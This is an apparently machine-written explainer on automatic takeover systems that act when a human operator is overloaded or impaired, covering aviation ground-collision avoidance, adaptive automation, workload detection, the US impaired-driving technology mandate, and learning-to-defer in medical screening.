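# Automatic takeover when an operator is overloaded or likely to fail

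## What does it mean for a system to take over because a person is failing?

In an automatic takeover, a machine starts to act, or blocks what a person is doing, without asking first. Engineers build such systems for work in which a brief lapse can kill, mostly flying and driving. Researchers have also tried a gentler version, in which software takes a task from someone who has too much to do and returns it when their workload drops.

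To strafe a target on the ground, a pilot dives, holds the gunsight on the target while firing the aircraft's gun, and has to pull up in time. In November 2006 Major Troy Gilbert, an American F-16 pilot, flew into the ground in Iraq on a second strafing pass. The official report, which the retired general Richard Lewis quotes in Air Force Magazine (2007), attributed the crash to "channelized attention" and "target fixation", because Gilbert kept watching the enemy vehicles until the aircraft was too low to recover. In November 2014 another F-16 pilot came within a fraction of a second of the ground in a steep strafing dive. The pull-up was started by the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), software that compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. The pilot, still conscious, pulled harder and lived. Air Force Magazine does not say what had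 held that pilot's attention, so fixation is only a guess in the second case, but the system would have pulled up whether or not the pilot was fixated.

The operator is the person doing the task, such as a pilot, driver, air traffic controller or clinician. Workload is how much of the operator's mental capacity the current tasks demand. It depends on the time available as well as the difficulty of the tasks, and on the kind of attention they require, so a pilot with too much to look at may still cope well with spoken messages. Situation awareness means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and foreseeing what comes next. It can be good or poor at any level of workload. A busy pilot may have an excellent grasp of where the aircraft is heading, and someone watching an autopilot may have a poor one despite having almost nothing to do.

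"Failing" therefore covers several different conditions. An unconscious pilot cannot act, an overloaded one drops some tasks to keep up with others, and a fixated one may be flying skilfully towards the wrong thing. A takeover that suits one of these pilots may be useless or dangerous for another.

### What sets a takeover off

A machine can detect failure only indirectly, through a measurement (the trigger) that its designers decided in advance was good enough evidence of failure. *Theory and Design of Adaptive Automation in Aviation Systems* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), a report for the US Navy, described four methods of triggering automation. Regrouped slightly by what the machine monitors, they rely on the operator's body, the operator's performance, the demands of the task, or a single critical event.

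Bodily triggers use signals such as heart rate, pupil size and the electrical activity of the brain. Their main advantage is that these signals are continuous. A pilot supervising an autopilot may think hard for minutes without pressing a button, which leaves the machine very little behaviour to measure. Glenn Wilson describes the usual method in *Human-Automation Interaction Research* (Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues, 2013). A classifier, a program that sorts measurements into categories, learns from recordings of people in known mental states. It then runs during the task and triggers assistance when the signals resemble those of an operator in trouble. The sensors can be expensive and can react to brief, meaningless fluctuations, and some operators will dislike wearing them all day.

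Performance is easier to measure, using signs such as steering error, slow reactions and missed signals. But by the time it has visibly dropped, it may be too late to help. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, points to a partial remedy in an experiment by Kaber and Riley (1999), who used declining performance on a secondary task as an early sign that the operator needed help with the main one.

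A system can also estimate load from the work alone, without measuring the person. Walden and Rouse (1978) modeled the pilot as a single server with a queue of tasks. Aircraft subsystems that need attention wait in the queue, and a large flying error goes to the front. The model predicts overload when tasks arrive faster than the pilot can handle them. In another model, Christopher Wickens's multiple resource theory, two tasks interfere when they draw on the same mental resource, so two verbal tasks interfere where a verbal and a spatial one may not. Such models can predict overload before it happens, which measurements cannot. But they usually describe an average operator, and Parasuraman and colleagues note that schemes based on an average operator take away tasks that the best pilots could have handled.

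Critical-event triggers are the simplest kind. Designers or commanders list the events beforehand, and automation starts when one occurs. In the fully automatic mode of Aegis, the US Navy's ship-defence system, the ship's defences act without the crew because the crew could not react in time. A more cautious mode prepares the missile but leaves the firing to a person. Parasuraman and colleagues report that planners deliberately keep the commander's rules few so that people can foresee their effects. The weakness of these rules is that they take no account of the operator's condition and are based on the assumption that the event would overwhelm anyone.

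A system may also take over when the operator's own commands contradict each other. In 1995, the pilots of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, responded at once to a ground-proximity alarm but did not retract the speed brakes they had used to descend, and the aircraft crashed. Inagaki argues that software could reasonably have retracted the brakes, since it is hard to imagine a pilot wanting maximum thrust and speed brakes together.

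Auto GCAS also has an event trigger. It infers trouble without measuring the pilot, on the assumption that a pilot who was aware of the ground and able to act would have pulled up by now. This is much safer than inferring overload from a pulse, because a second before impact there are very few other reasons for not having pulled up. The inference is also much narrower, since it doesn't reveal why the pilot is late or whether the same pilot will be fit to fly a minute later.

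### From a warning to a block

Once the trigger fires, the system can respond with more or less force.

| Response | What the system does | What the operator can still do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn | Signals a danger | Anything, including nothing | Ground-proximity alarm in an airliner |
| Propose | Suggests an action, or offers to take a task | Accept or refuse | Cockpit instruction to climb away from another aircraft |
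| Resist | Pushes against the operator's input | Push harder | Steering force that nudges a car back into its lane |
| Act | Starts a manoeuvre without consent | Join in or cancel, where the design permits | Auto GCAS |
| Block | Stops the operator's input from taking effect | Nothing that crosses the limit | Flight-envelope protection |

A soft protection resists the operator but yields to a stronger input, whereas a hard protection is a block that the operator cannot override while it lasts. Billings (1991), in *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*, gives an example of hard protection from fly-by-wire aircraft, in which computers pass the pilot's commands to the control surfaces. Some of these computers prevent the pilot from flying outside preset limits. Auto GCAS is milder, despite its dramatic pull-up, because the pilot can end the manoeuvre at any time, according to Edwards Air Force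 Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe*.

One system may move through several levels of intervention within seconds. Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* describes how Auto GCAS first prompts the pilot to evade. If the pilot doesn't respond, it takes control, rolls the aircraft upright and climbs, then returns control to the pilot (the handback).

Engineers often use a finer scale, published by Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank in 1978. It runs from level 1, where the computer gives no help, to level 10, where it acts and ignores the human. Levels 5 to 7 matter most here. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion only if the person approves. At level 6, it goes ahead unless the person vetoes it within a limited time. At level 7, it acts and then informs the person. Inagaki places the limit of human authority between levels 5 and 6, and automatic ground-collision avoidance at level 6,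 just past that limit.

The scale handles resistance badly because it ranks who decides and barely covers two parties pushing on the same steering wheel. For that, Inagaki borrows another distinction from Sheridan, between sharing, where human and machine work on one function at the same time, and trading, where the function passes from one to the other. Resistance is a kind of sharing. Auto GCAS trades control, although the pilot who pulled harder in 2014 turned this into sharing partway through.

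### Adaptive and adaptable automation

An ordinary autopilot is static, meaning that once the pilot switches it on, the division of work stays the same until the pilot changes it. *Optimizing Adaptive Automation in Aviation* (Vogl, D'Alessandro and colleagues, 2024), a review for the US Army, contrasts this with two more flexible designs. In adaptable automation, the operator decides when to reassign tasks and how much the machine does. In adaptive automation, the system makes these changes itself, in response to the operator's state or the situation. It can take tasks from an overloaded pilot and give some back to a bored one.

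Automation is adaptive only if a rule ties each transfer of control to better performance, safety or a tolerable workload. Inagaki imagines a crew who have set up an automatic landing when the air traffic controller, because of strong winds, sends them to a runway without the equipment for it. They disconnect the autopilot and fly a stressful manual approach over mountains. This transfer from machine to human isn't adaptive, because it comes at about the worst time for the crew's workload.

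A handoff can be forced or voluntary. In a forced handoff, the system alone decides to move the task. In a voluntary handoff, the system proposes the move and the operator accepts or refuses. Adaptable automation avoids forced handoffs altogether by having the operator choose the level of automation, but Vogl and colleagues point out that choosing the right level adds another task for a pilot who may already have too many.

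Rescue and relief differ enough that findings about one may not apply to the other. A rescue system such as Auto GCAS takes control for seconds, when the alternative is a crash. A relief system that adapts to workload might hold a task for minutes, on weaker evidence of need, when the operator would otherwise perform somewhat worse.

### From the dead-man's handle to the driver's eyes

Railways had automatic takeover long before computers. The dead-man's handle, familiar on electric trains since the early twentieth century, cuts the power and applies the brakes if the driver lets go. It is a crude performance trigger, because a driver who slumps onto the handle can keep it held in place. Later railways therefore added devices that require the driver to respond again at intervals.

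Researchers first asked which jobs to give to people and which to machines. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a famous list of what each did better. Raja Parasuraman, writing in Hancock and colleagues, traces the idea of dividing the work flexibly to the computer pioneer J. C. R. Licklider in 1960. William Rouse gave that idea a working form. In 1974, on a US Air Force project at the University of Illinois, his group found that pilot and computer sometimes chose reasonable courses of action that conflicted with each other. Fixed lists did not help, since either could often do the job, so the group began to ask when each should do it. Rouse's 1988 article called the result adaptive aiding. Rouse recalled that pilots' comments in 1974 and 1975 ran from "thoughtful cautions to outright ridicule", and that by 1987 they were positive but still conservative.

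Evidence for adaptive automation came later than the theory. In their Navy report, Parasuraman and colleagues acknowledged that nobody had yet reliably demonstrated its benefits in a laboratory, a simulator or a cockpit. The Navy paid for experiments, and through the 1990s researchers tested the idea on people doing several simulated flying tasks at once. In 2013, Parasuraman wrote that adaptive automation had eased some known problems of automation, such as uneven workload, but he listed as unresolved whether the system or the user should start the change. Vogl and colleagues still treat adaptive automation largely as a design for future aircraft, whereas event-triggered systems such as Aegis and Auto GCAS have gone into service.

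Operator monitoring is now in everyday use in cars, where cameras track the driver's eyes and head for signs of sleepiness or distraction. Most of these systems only warn the driver, but some cars will slow to a stop if the driver stays unresponsive.

### Who has the last word

The main design philosophy in this field, human-centred automation, starts from the operator's authority. Billings, a NASA researcher, aimed to make automation as useful to pilots as possible "without compromising human authority". In the strict form that Inagaki states, the operator must remain the final authority, and only the operator may decide when and how tasks pass between human and machine. Billings's basic definition, as the National Academies quote it, is looser and requires only that automation work cooperatively with people towards stated objectives. A forced handoff could satisfy this definition but not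 the strict principle.

There are good reasons for the strict version. Computers fail because of broken hardware, faulty software or bad data, and a machine that can take over is one more thing for the operator to watch. But Rouse pointed out a dilemma in 1988, which is that when people most need an aid, they "will have few resources to devote to interacting with the aid". Someone with enough spare attention to instruct and supervise the aid could probably have done the job alone.

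The severity of the dilemma depends on the kind of failure. The student pilot in Shapiro's account blacked out in a turn of more than 8 g while the instructor called over the radio for a recovery. The student could not have responded to any proposal, and Auto GCAS saved the aircraft. The dilemma is less severe for an operator who is merely busy, because approving a proposal takes far less attention than instructing a machine. Even so, Harris, Hancock and Arthur (1993) found that tired people handling several tasks were less likely to switch on automation when they should have used it, which suggests that leaving the choice to the operator has drawbacks even when the operator is far from unconscious.

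Automatic takeover can also cause problems, even when the system works as designed. A nuisance activation is a takeover that follows the design but is unnecessary in the circumstances, while an erroneous activation results from a fault or false data. Automation surprise occurs when the system does something the operator did not expect and cannot immediately explain, for instance because its trigger condition differs slightly from the one the operator had in mind. Over-reliance is trusting a system to catch problems it may miss, and therefore watching less. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) warn in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* that pilots who believe Auto GCAS will always save them may fly more aggressively.

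## Can a system tell that a person is overloaded or impaired?

Auto GCAS doesn't need to assess the pilot's condition, but a system that steps in because someone is overloaded or impaired has to estimate that condition from indirect signs, such as pulse, gaze or a car drifting in its lane. Even a blood-alcohol sensor can't measure impairment exactly, since the same alcohol level impairs some people more than others.

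A system might monitor an air traffic controller's heart to detect overload. The sensor, a set of electrodes on the chest, records a voltage. Software finds each heartbeat and reduces the recording to a few numbers, called features, such as the average pulse over the last minute and how much the gaps between beats varied. A classifier uses these features to estimate the chance of overload, say 70%. If the estimate exceeds a threshold that the designers chose, the system acts, perhaps by taking over a routine task.

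Errors early in this chain carry through to the end. A loose electrode produces false heartbeats, which the classifier treats like real ones. Averaging over a minute smooths out noise but delays the detection of a sudden overload. Designers can require the estimate to stay high for several seconds before the system acts, which avoids some false alarms but adds more delay. Lowering the threshold catches more overloaded people but also interrupts more people who are coping, because it doesn't make the estimate more accurate. The best setting therefore depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is.

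### What each signal measures

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. When people concentrate harder, theta waves (about 4 to 8 cycles a second) tend to strengthen at the front of the head, and alpha waves (about 8 to 12) tend to weaken towards the back. But a blink or a clenched jaw produces a larger voltage than the brain does, and pilots and drivers blink, talk and turn their heads all the time. Sleepiness can also strengthen theta waves, so a crude classifier may mistake a drowsy operator for an overloaded one and take tasks away, which could make the drowsiness worse. Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) shines light through the skull to track blood oxygen in the brain. Movement disrupts it less, but blood flow lags several seconds behind brain activity.

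The gaps between a healthy person's heartbeats vary, partly with breathing. Mental effort tends to reduce this heart-rate variability, but so do fear and physical exertion. Speech also affects the measurement by changing breathing, which makes it harder to monitor controllers, who talk for much of their shift. The slower rhythms in the signal take minutes to measure, which is far too long in an emergency.

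Pupils widen when people think hard, usually by less than half a millimetre. Light can change them by several millimetres, so flying out of cloud or driving under street lamps easily hides the effect. In some memory experiments, pupils stopped widening, or shrank, once people had more to remember than they could hold, so an operator who has given up may look much like one who is relaxed.

Gaze tracking records where the eyes point, how long they stay there and how widely they scan. Overloaded people tend to check fewer places. But people can look straight at something without noticing it, as drivers do when they pull out in front of a motorcycle. Steady attention does not guarantee safety either. An eye tracker in Major Gilbert's F-16 would have recorded a pilot watching the target closely, which is correct in a strafing run but fatal if it goes on too long.

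Task-demand models, such as Walden and Rouse's queue of cockpit tasks, estimate workload from the tasks themselves instead of from these signals. A model for air traffic control might count the aircraft in a sector. Such models treat a rested expert and an exhausted novice alike, and they can't detect that an operator is drunk. They also miss any demand that nobody listed in advance, such as a sick passenger.

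All the bodily signals track effort more closely than failure. People often keep their performance up by trying harder, so someone straining but coping can look like someone straining and about to make a mistake. Das, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) note in *A Systematic Review of Ground-Truth Labeling and Prediction* that combining sensors can improve accuracy. The benefit should be greatest when the sensors go wrong for unrelated reasons. But a sudden fright affects pulse, pupils and breathing together, so checking all three would still give a wrong reading.

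### Who decides what counts as overload?

To train a classifier to recognize high workload, someone has to decide which examples show it. Das and colleagues reviewed 75 studies from 2015 to 2025 that used machine learning to estimate workload, and found no agreed way to do this. In 41 of the studies (55%), researchers based the labels mainly on task difficulty or participants' performance. In 21 (28%), they relied on participants' own ratings afterward. The remaining 13 used fixed rules, automatic grouping of the data, or a mix of ratings and objective measures.

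The usual rating form is the NASA Task Load Index, on which people score a task they have just finished for qualities including mental demand, time pressure, effort and frustration. A single score may cover a twenty-minute session in which the hard part lasted ninety seconds, and a classifier trained on that score treats the other minutes as equally hard. People also misremember how demanding a task was. Das and colleagues conclude that models trained on such ratings can generally make only rough distinctions, such as easy versus hard, which are a poor basis for deciding when to take a task away.

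Labels based on task difficulty look more objective, but they ignore differences between people. Everyone in the hard condition is labelled "high workload", including participants who found it easy. A classifier could then score well just by recognising which version of the task someone was doing, perhaps because the hard version involved more hand movements. Researchers have occasionally based the labels on thresholds in bodily signals instead, which is close to circular if the classifier also uses bodily signals as inputs.

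Das and colleagues describe a promising remedy from McKendrick's group in 2019. The group used the Rasch model, a method from educational testing that jointly estimates how hard the questions are and how able each test-taker is. Labels made this way reflect how hard the task was for each person. Classifiers trained on these labels performed better than those trained on difficulty alone, and the method supported transfer to other people and tasks.

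### Does a model work on someone new?

People differ in resting pulse, pupils and brain rhythms, so a model can score well by learning the individual traits of the people in its training data. A fairer test uses people who were left out of that data.

In the 2025 review, 57 studies reported how accurately their models sorted workload into levels. The 44 that trained and tested on the same people averaged 85.6%, while the 13 that tested on new people averaged 80.3%. This five-point gap doesn't measure how much accuracy any one model loses on new people, because the averages come from different studies with different tasks and numbers of workload levels. The spread of results is more worrying, with 38% of the same-person studies reporting accuracy above 90%, compared with 8% of the new-person studies. More than half of the new-person studies fell below 80%.

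Some models have scored high on new people, but under easy conditions. The highest score, 98.7%, came from EEG recordings of ten men doing a simple memory test. In an fNIRS study of 22 participants, the model scored about 94% when separating two levels of memory load and about 80% when separating more.

A model's accuracy can fall more when the task changes than when the person changes. Das and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Zhao and others in which a model was 95% accurate within one level of difficulty. Its accuracy fell to 72% across levels and to 54% on a different task, which is close to chance if there were only two levels to choose from. This matters for a system meant to help in emergencies, since an emergency is likely to differ from anything in the training data.

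Most of this evidence also comes from recordings that researchers analysed afterwards. Only 11 of the 75 studies estimated workload while people were working, and only seven used the estimate to change the task or the assistance during the experiment. In 64 of the papers, researchers proposed such a system but didn't test one.

### Predicting failure from the control panel

Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, tried to use only data that a plant's computers already record, without wearable sensors. They recruited 92 people, mainly master's students in chemical engineering, to deal with three faults in a simulated formaldehyde plant. In the easiest, the automatic pressure control on a tank failed, and participants had to adjust the nitrogen flow by hand. In the medium one, they had to switch to a backup nitrogen supply that was slow to start. In the hardest,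 many alarms went off while the reactor was at risk of overheating, and they had to keep it under control for 18 minutes. Four equal groups had different levels of support, from an unfiltered list of alarms to an AI system that explained the fault and suggested steps to fix it.

The researchers then used data from 87 participants to build models that classified each run as a success or a failure. The inputs included how quickly people responded, how many alarms went off, how many alarms they acknowledged, and how many plant displays they opened. The best model was a Bayesian network, which represents how the inputs depend on one another and calculates the probability of each outcome. It classified 89.5% of runs correctly and identified 77.8% of the failures. When it predicted failure, it was right 83.8% of the time.

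Participants succeeded in about 72% of runs, so a model that always predicted success would have been right 72% of the time. By the network's estimates, participants nearly always succeeded in the easiest scenario, and succeeded in the hardest between 22% and 52% of the time, depending on their group. A rule that predicted failure in the hardest scenario and success in the other two would have been right about 82% of the time. More than half of the network's improvement over this 72% baseline could have come from the difficulty of the scenario, without any information about how the operator behaved.

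Amazu and colleagues also did not test whether the first few minutes of data were enough to predict failure while there was still time to help. The most informative input was the number of alarms, which they counted over the whole scenario. A plant heading for shutdown sets off more alarms, so a high count may partly result from the failure it is meant to predict.

Their results do support the idea that an operator's mental state matters. In a second type of model, participants' ratings of their own workload and situation awareness both helped to predict failure, and the number of alarms was no longer a predictor. This model was no more accurate overall (84%, compared with 86% for the first type). Reaction time, an obvious candidate for a trigger, did not help to predict failure in either type of model.

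Individual differences are a problem here too. Amazu and colleagues cite an earlier control-room study by Braarud in which models estimated workload from speech and system logs. The models were 61% accurate on data from crews and averaged about 72% when trained for a single operator.

### Why an accurate detector can be wrong most of the time

Experimenters often make hard and easy periods about equally common, but real operators may be overloaded only occasionally. Suppose a detector correctly classifies 80% of readings from overloaded people and 80% of readings from everyone else. If half of 1,000 readings come from overloaded people, it raises 400 correct alarms and 100 false ones, so 80% of its alarms are correct. If only 50 readings do, it raises 40 correct alarms and 190 false ones, so only 17% are correct.

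The proportion of cases in which the condition is really present is the base rate. When it is low, even a small error rate among the many healthy cases produces more alarms than the few real cases do. For a system that stops impaired drivers, the calculation is:

share of stops that are justified = (impaired trips × detection rate) ÷ (impaired trips × detection rate + sober trips × false-alarm rate)

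A US law already depends on this calculation. Section 24220 of the Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act of 2021 tells the government to require "advanced drunk and impaired driving prevention technology" in new passenger vehicles. The technology may monitor how someone drives, measure whether the driver's blood alcohol is at or above the legal limit, or do both. If it detects a problem, it must prevent or limit the vehicle's operation. It must also work passively, which the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the road-safety regulator, interprets as without any direct action by the people in the car. In the terms used for other automatic takeovers, this is a block triggered by the operator's condition.

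Congress set a deadline of November 2024 for the final rule and allowed an extension of up to three years. NHTSA's *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026), a February report to Congress, explains that the agency still had no rule because it had found no commercially available technology that detects alcohol impairment both accurately and passively. A public-private programme has worked on breath and touch sensors since 2008, but no car in production can passively measure whether a driver is over the limit. Several states are testing breath sensors in their own vehicles, but these are "directed" sensors, which need the driver's cooperation. Most driver-monitoring cameras already in cars look for drowsiness, inattention or sudden illness rather than alcohol impairment.

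NHTSA also lacks a way to test compliance. A safety standard has to be objective enough for a manufacturer to know in advance whether a car will pass, and repeated tests with drunk volunteers would be impractical. The agency has built a prototype device that imitates an impaired person's breath, and is exploring a device for testing touch sensors. Camera systems that assess a driver's face and driving would need different tests.

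The agency worries mainly about the number of mistakes. It cites estimates of 227 billion driving trips and 127 million episodes of alcohol-impaired driving in the United States a year. If each episode counts as one trip, about one trip in 1,800 involves an impaired driver. The table applies the formula to these figures, assuming that the detector is equally accurate for sober and impaired drivers and that every detection leads to a stop.

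| Trips classified correctly | False stops a year | Justified stops a year | Impaired trips missed | Share of stops that are justified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2.27 billion | 126 million | 1.3 million | 5% |
| 99.9% | 227 million | 127 million | 127,000 | 36% |
| 99.99% | 23 million | 127 million | 13,000 | 85% |

Even at 99.9% accuracy, nearly two stops in three would be mistakes. Someone who makes a thousand trips a year, or two to three a day, could expect about one false stop a year. NHTSA gave a lower estimate, writing that 99.9% accuracy could produce "millions to tens of millions" of errors a year, counting both false stops and impaired drivers the system missed. It showed no calculation, and its range would fit 99.99% better. The difference doesn't change the practical conclusion, because NHTSA knows of no technology that claims to come close to 99.9%.

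The inputs are rough. The trip figure comes from a 2022 survey. The impairment figure comes from 2020, a pandemic year, and depends on people admitting that they drove after drinking too much. If the true number of impaired trips were twice as high, 53% of the stops made by a 99.9% accurate system would be justified.

A uniform error rate is also a simplification. A breath sensor should easily clear someone who has drunk nothing, but separating drivers just below the limit from those just above it is harder. NHTSA says that error rates around the limit are still unacceptably high. If most errors fell there, there could be far fewer false stops than the table suggests, and many of the people stopped would at least have been drinking. A camera system lacks this advantage, since tiredness or a medical condition may make a sober driver look or drive like a drunk one. Its errors could also fall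 repeatedly on the same people, for the same reason that workload models work less well for newcomers. A driver whose normal eye movements resemble impairment might be unable to start the car day after day.

The possible benefit is also large. Crashes involving drivers at or above the alcohol limit killed 12,429 people in 2023, about 30% of US road deaths. The campaign group Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD, 2026) cites an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety estimate that the law would save more than 10,000 lives a year once fully in force. With 227 million false stops, that would be about one life saved for every 20,000 false stops. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what a false stop does to the driver. A car that won't start in a driveway may only make someone late, but NHTSA warns that stopping a moving car in its lane could have "significant unintended consequences".

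Congress has been arguing about the mandate while the technology matures. On 22 January 2026, the House of Representatives voted 268 to 164 against an amendment by Thomas Massie to cut off funding for the rule, Hoodline (2026) reported. Fifty-seven Republicans joined 211 Democrats in opposing it, according to the motoring site Carscoops. The vote left in place the 2021 instruction to write a standard, but carmakers do not have to install anything yet. Opponents call the technology a "kill switch", but MADD points out that the law does not authorise the government to shut down cars remotely.

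In June 2026 the House Appropriations Committee voted 34 to 27 to approve a transport funding bill that would block money for developing the mandated rule (Bloomberg Government, *House Panel Moves Bill Blocking Drunk Driving ‘Kill Switch’*, 2026). Under the amendment, the transportation secretary "may study" the technology instead. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) still had its own version of the bill in draft in mid-November. NHTSA had not formally proposed a rule by 24 October, according to *KILL-SWITCH UPDATE* (Fix, 2026), a column critical of the mandate.

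A second check could reduce the number of false stops. Suppose a passive sensor that is 99.9% accurate flags a driver, who must then take a breath test that wrongly fails one sober person in a hundred. If the two tests' errors are unrelated, 227 million false stops fall to about 2.3 million. But the driver has to blow into a device, so a design that depends on the breath test may not satisfy a law that requires passive detection.

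Detectors also do better when they monitor only people who are more likely to be impaired. If one trip in 20 involved an impaired driver, 98% of stops by a 99.9% accurate system would be justified. Many US states already require people convicted of drunk driving to use ignition interlocks, which won't let a car start until the driver passes a breath test. NHTSA says these devices are proven to work for that group. They are not passive, and their task is much easier than that of a sensor in every new car, because drivers with a conviction are more likely than others to try to drive drunk.

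## Can a system predict which decisions a person will get wrong?

A system can assess the case in front of a doctor instead of measuring how tired or overloaded the doctor is. Most radiologists misread certain scans, and most bank analysts mistake certain fraudulent payments for legitimate ones, even when they are alert. If software can learn to identify these cases from past records, it can step in without anyone having to wear a sensor.

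### Errors that show up in the records

Some of the best evidence that human error is predictable comes from emergency rooms, where doctors decide whom to test for a heart attack. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2022), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, trained a model to estimate each patient's risk from the records, then compared its estimates with the doctors' choices. The doctors tested patients who were predictably at low risk and gained nothing from the test. They also left predictably high-risk patients untested, some of whom went on to have serious heart problems or die. Payment for each test could explain the overtesting but not the undertesting. Mullainathan and Obermeyer suggest that doctors think about risk too simply and give too much weight to typical signs such as chest pain.

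But a doctor who skips the test may have noticed something that isn't in the record. It is hard to check whether the doctor was right, because nobody knows what the test would have found. In this selective-labels problem, people's decisions determine which outcomes appear in the data. A bank has the same problem with payments it blocks, since it may never learn which were legitimate.

Mullainathan and Obermeyer addressed this problem by comparing emergency shifts. Some shifts test more patients than others, and patients don't choose when to arrive based on how much a shift tests. If high-risk patients do better when they arrive on a high-testing shift, doctors on the other shifts are probably missing people who needed a test. The comparison confirmed both kinds of error. However, the evidence is about groups of patients, so a doctor may still be right about a particular one.

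### Learning to defer

Learning to defer is a method of training software to divide cases between a machine and a person. One model, the classifier, predicts the answer. A second rule, the rejector, decides whether that answer stands or the case goes to the person. Training requires past cases with both the correct answer and the person's answer, and it aims to minimise the errors of the whole system:

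system loss = average over all cases of { (1 − r) × [machine wrong] + r × ([person wrong] + c) }

Here r is 0 if the machine decides the case and 1 if the person does. Each square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 if false. The penalty for using the person's time is c, measured in errors. If c is zero, the best rule is to give each case to whichever is more likely to be right.

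Suppose a hospital has three scans to read, and ignore the cost of time for now.

| Scan | Chance the machine is right | Chance the radiologist is right | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 90% | Machine |
| B | 60% | 85% | Radiologist |
| C | 65% | 50% | Machine |

On average, the radiologist alone would make 0.75 errors on these three scans and the machine alone would make 0.80. Dividing the scans between them as in the table reduces this to 0.55, even though the machine is the weaker reader overall. A simpler system might hand over every scan on which the machine was less than 70% sure. It would also send scan C to the radiologist, who is even less reliable than the machine on that scan, and would make 0.70 errors. Handing over scan B prevents 0.25 errors on average, so it is worthwhile if c is below 0.25.

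In 1970 C. K. Chow studied how far a classifier could reduce its errors by declining to answer some cases. Later versions of this method usually set a fixed penalty for each refusal and did not account for who would handle the case next. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) introduced learning to defer, which takes that person into account. In its hypothetical example, a program is bad at recognising melanomas without pigment, but the doctor working with it is worse, so the program should answer despite its doubts. The paper also proves that the older method is a special case of learning to defer, in which the person's expected loss is the same on every case. Its experiments used partly synthetic data with simulated decision-makers because real decision records were hard to get.

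Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, applied a similar idea to photographs of the eye, which doctors check for damage caused by diabetes. They ranked the photographs by the doctors' expected error minus the algorithm's. Doctors had an error rate of about 5.5% and the algorithm about 4%, while dividing the photographs between them in the best way lowered it to about 3.5%. The algorithm made no errors on roughly 40% of the photographs but many on a small group of others. Part of the gain came from using the doctors' saved time to have more of them judge each remaining photograph, so a clinic that cut staff instead would lose that part.

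Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, showed why it can be a mistake to train the machine first and compare its confidence with the person's afterwards. If patients fall into two groups and an expert is perfect on the larger one, a simple classifier trained on everybody may compromise between the groups and do badly on both. It would be more useful if it specialised in the smaller group and left the larger one to the expert, but it can only learn to do this if training includes the expert's answers.

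They also made the method practical to train. The system loss counts errors as 0 or 1, so a small change to the model usually leaves it unchanged, and standard training methods can't tell which way to adjust. Mozannar and Sontag treated "defer" as one more possible answer and used a smooth substitute:

training loss = −log p(correct answer) − [person right] × log p(defer)

The p terms are the probabilities the model assigns to each option. Training therefore always favours the correct answer, and also favours deferring on cases the person got right. Minimising this loss provably leads to the best possible rule if the model is flexible enough and has enough data.

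### Results with real clinicians

Hospitals rarely have as much data as this proof assumes. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) tested the method on real radiologists' readings of 324 chest X-rays, covering 14 kinds of finding. The AI alone was right 92.0% of the time, radiologists alone 91.9%, and radiologists who saw the AI's output 92.3%. Ordinary learning to defer scored 92.0%, no better than the AI alone. When the rejector could also send a case to a radiologist together with the AI's output, accuracy rose to 97.5%, with 38% of cases going to a radiologist.

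This is a large improvement, but the rejector did equally well when given only the name of the disease, without the X-ray. It seems to have learned which diseases to assign to whom, which a hospital could do with a short written rule, and little about which individual scans a radiologist would misread. Sun and colleagues found similar gains on two larger sets of X-rays, but there they had to simulate the AI and the AI-assisted radiologists.

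Knowing which kinds of case people tend to get wrong may still be useful. In *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist*, a study of liver scarring, radiologists were better than the software at diagnosing cirrhosis but worse at diagnosing early scarring. A decision model that drew on both reduced the number of scans needing a radiologist by 74% to 92%.

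### Taking the case or questioning the answer

A system that expects a person to make a mistake can decide the case itself without showing it to the person, which is an automatic takeover of a single decision. The system can also wait for the person's answer and raise an alert if it looks wrong, or ask for a second opinion. All three approaches have been tried on a large scale in breast-cancer screening.

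A trial in Spain came close to silent reassignment. *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026) compared two ways of reading the same 31,301 women's scans. In the standard method, two radiologists read every scan independently. In the other, the AI classed low-risk scans as normal with no human reading, and two radiologists read the rest with its help. The AI strategy cut the radiologists' workload by 63.6% and raised cancer detection from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women. It also increased recalls for further tests by 14.8%, more than the trial's limit allowed. Classing scans as normal automatically saved time but can't have added any detections, so the extra cancers must have been found in the scans that radiologists read with AI help.

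*Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a meta-analysis covering more than a million examinations, found that designs of this general kind cut recalls by an average of 11%. Across all the designs it covered, cancer detection was about the same as with two radiologists.

These screening systems sort scans by the likelihood of cancer, without estimating how likely a given radiologist is to be wrong, so they are closer to Chow's classifier than to learning to defer. They work if radiologists have little to add on the scans that the AI rates least likely to show cancer. German data support that assumption. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 119 radiologists at 12 sites. In the group with AI support, the AI marked about 155,000 women's scans as normal, and radiologists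 found 20 cancers among them. With radiologists reading every scan, the detection rate was 17.6% higher in this group than in the group without AI. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that it would still have been 16.7% higher if nobody had read the scans marked normal.

The German system also alerted radiologists when they had called a scan normal but the AI rated it highly suspicious. Among 260,739 women, radiologists saw 2,233 of these alerts, changed their assessment after 1,077 and diagnosed 204 cancers as a result. About one alert in eleven led to a cancer diagnosis, whereas screening found cancer in only about six women in 1,000 overall. But 61 of the 204 were early, non-invasive cancers, some of which might never have caused harm. The study was also not randomised, and some of its authors worked for the company that makes the software. Nobody yet knew how many of the rejected alerts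 were correct.

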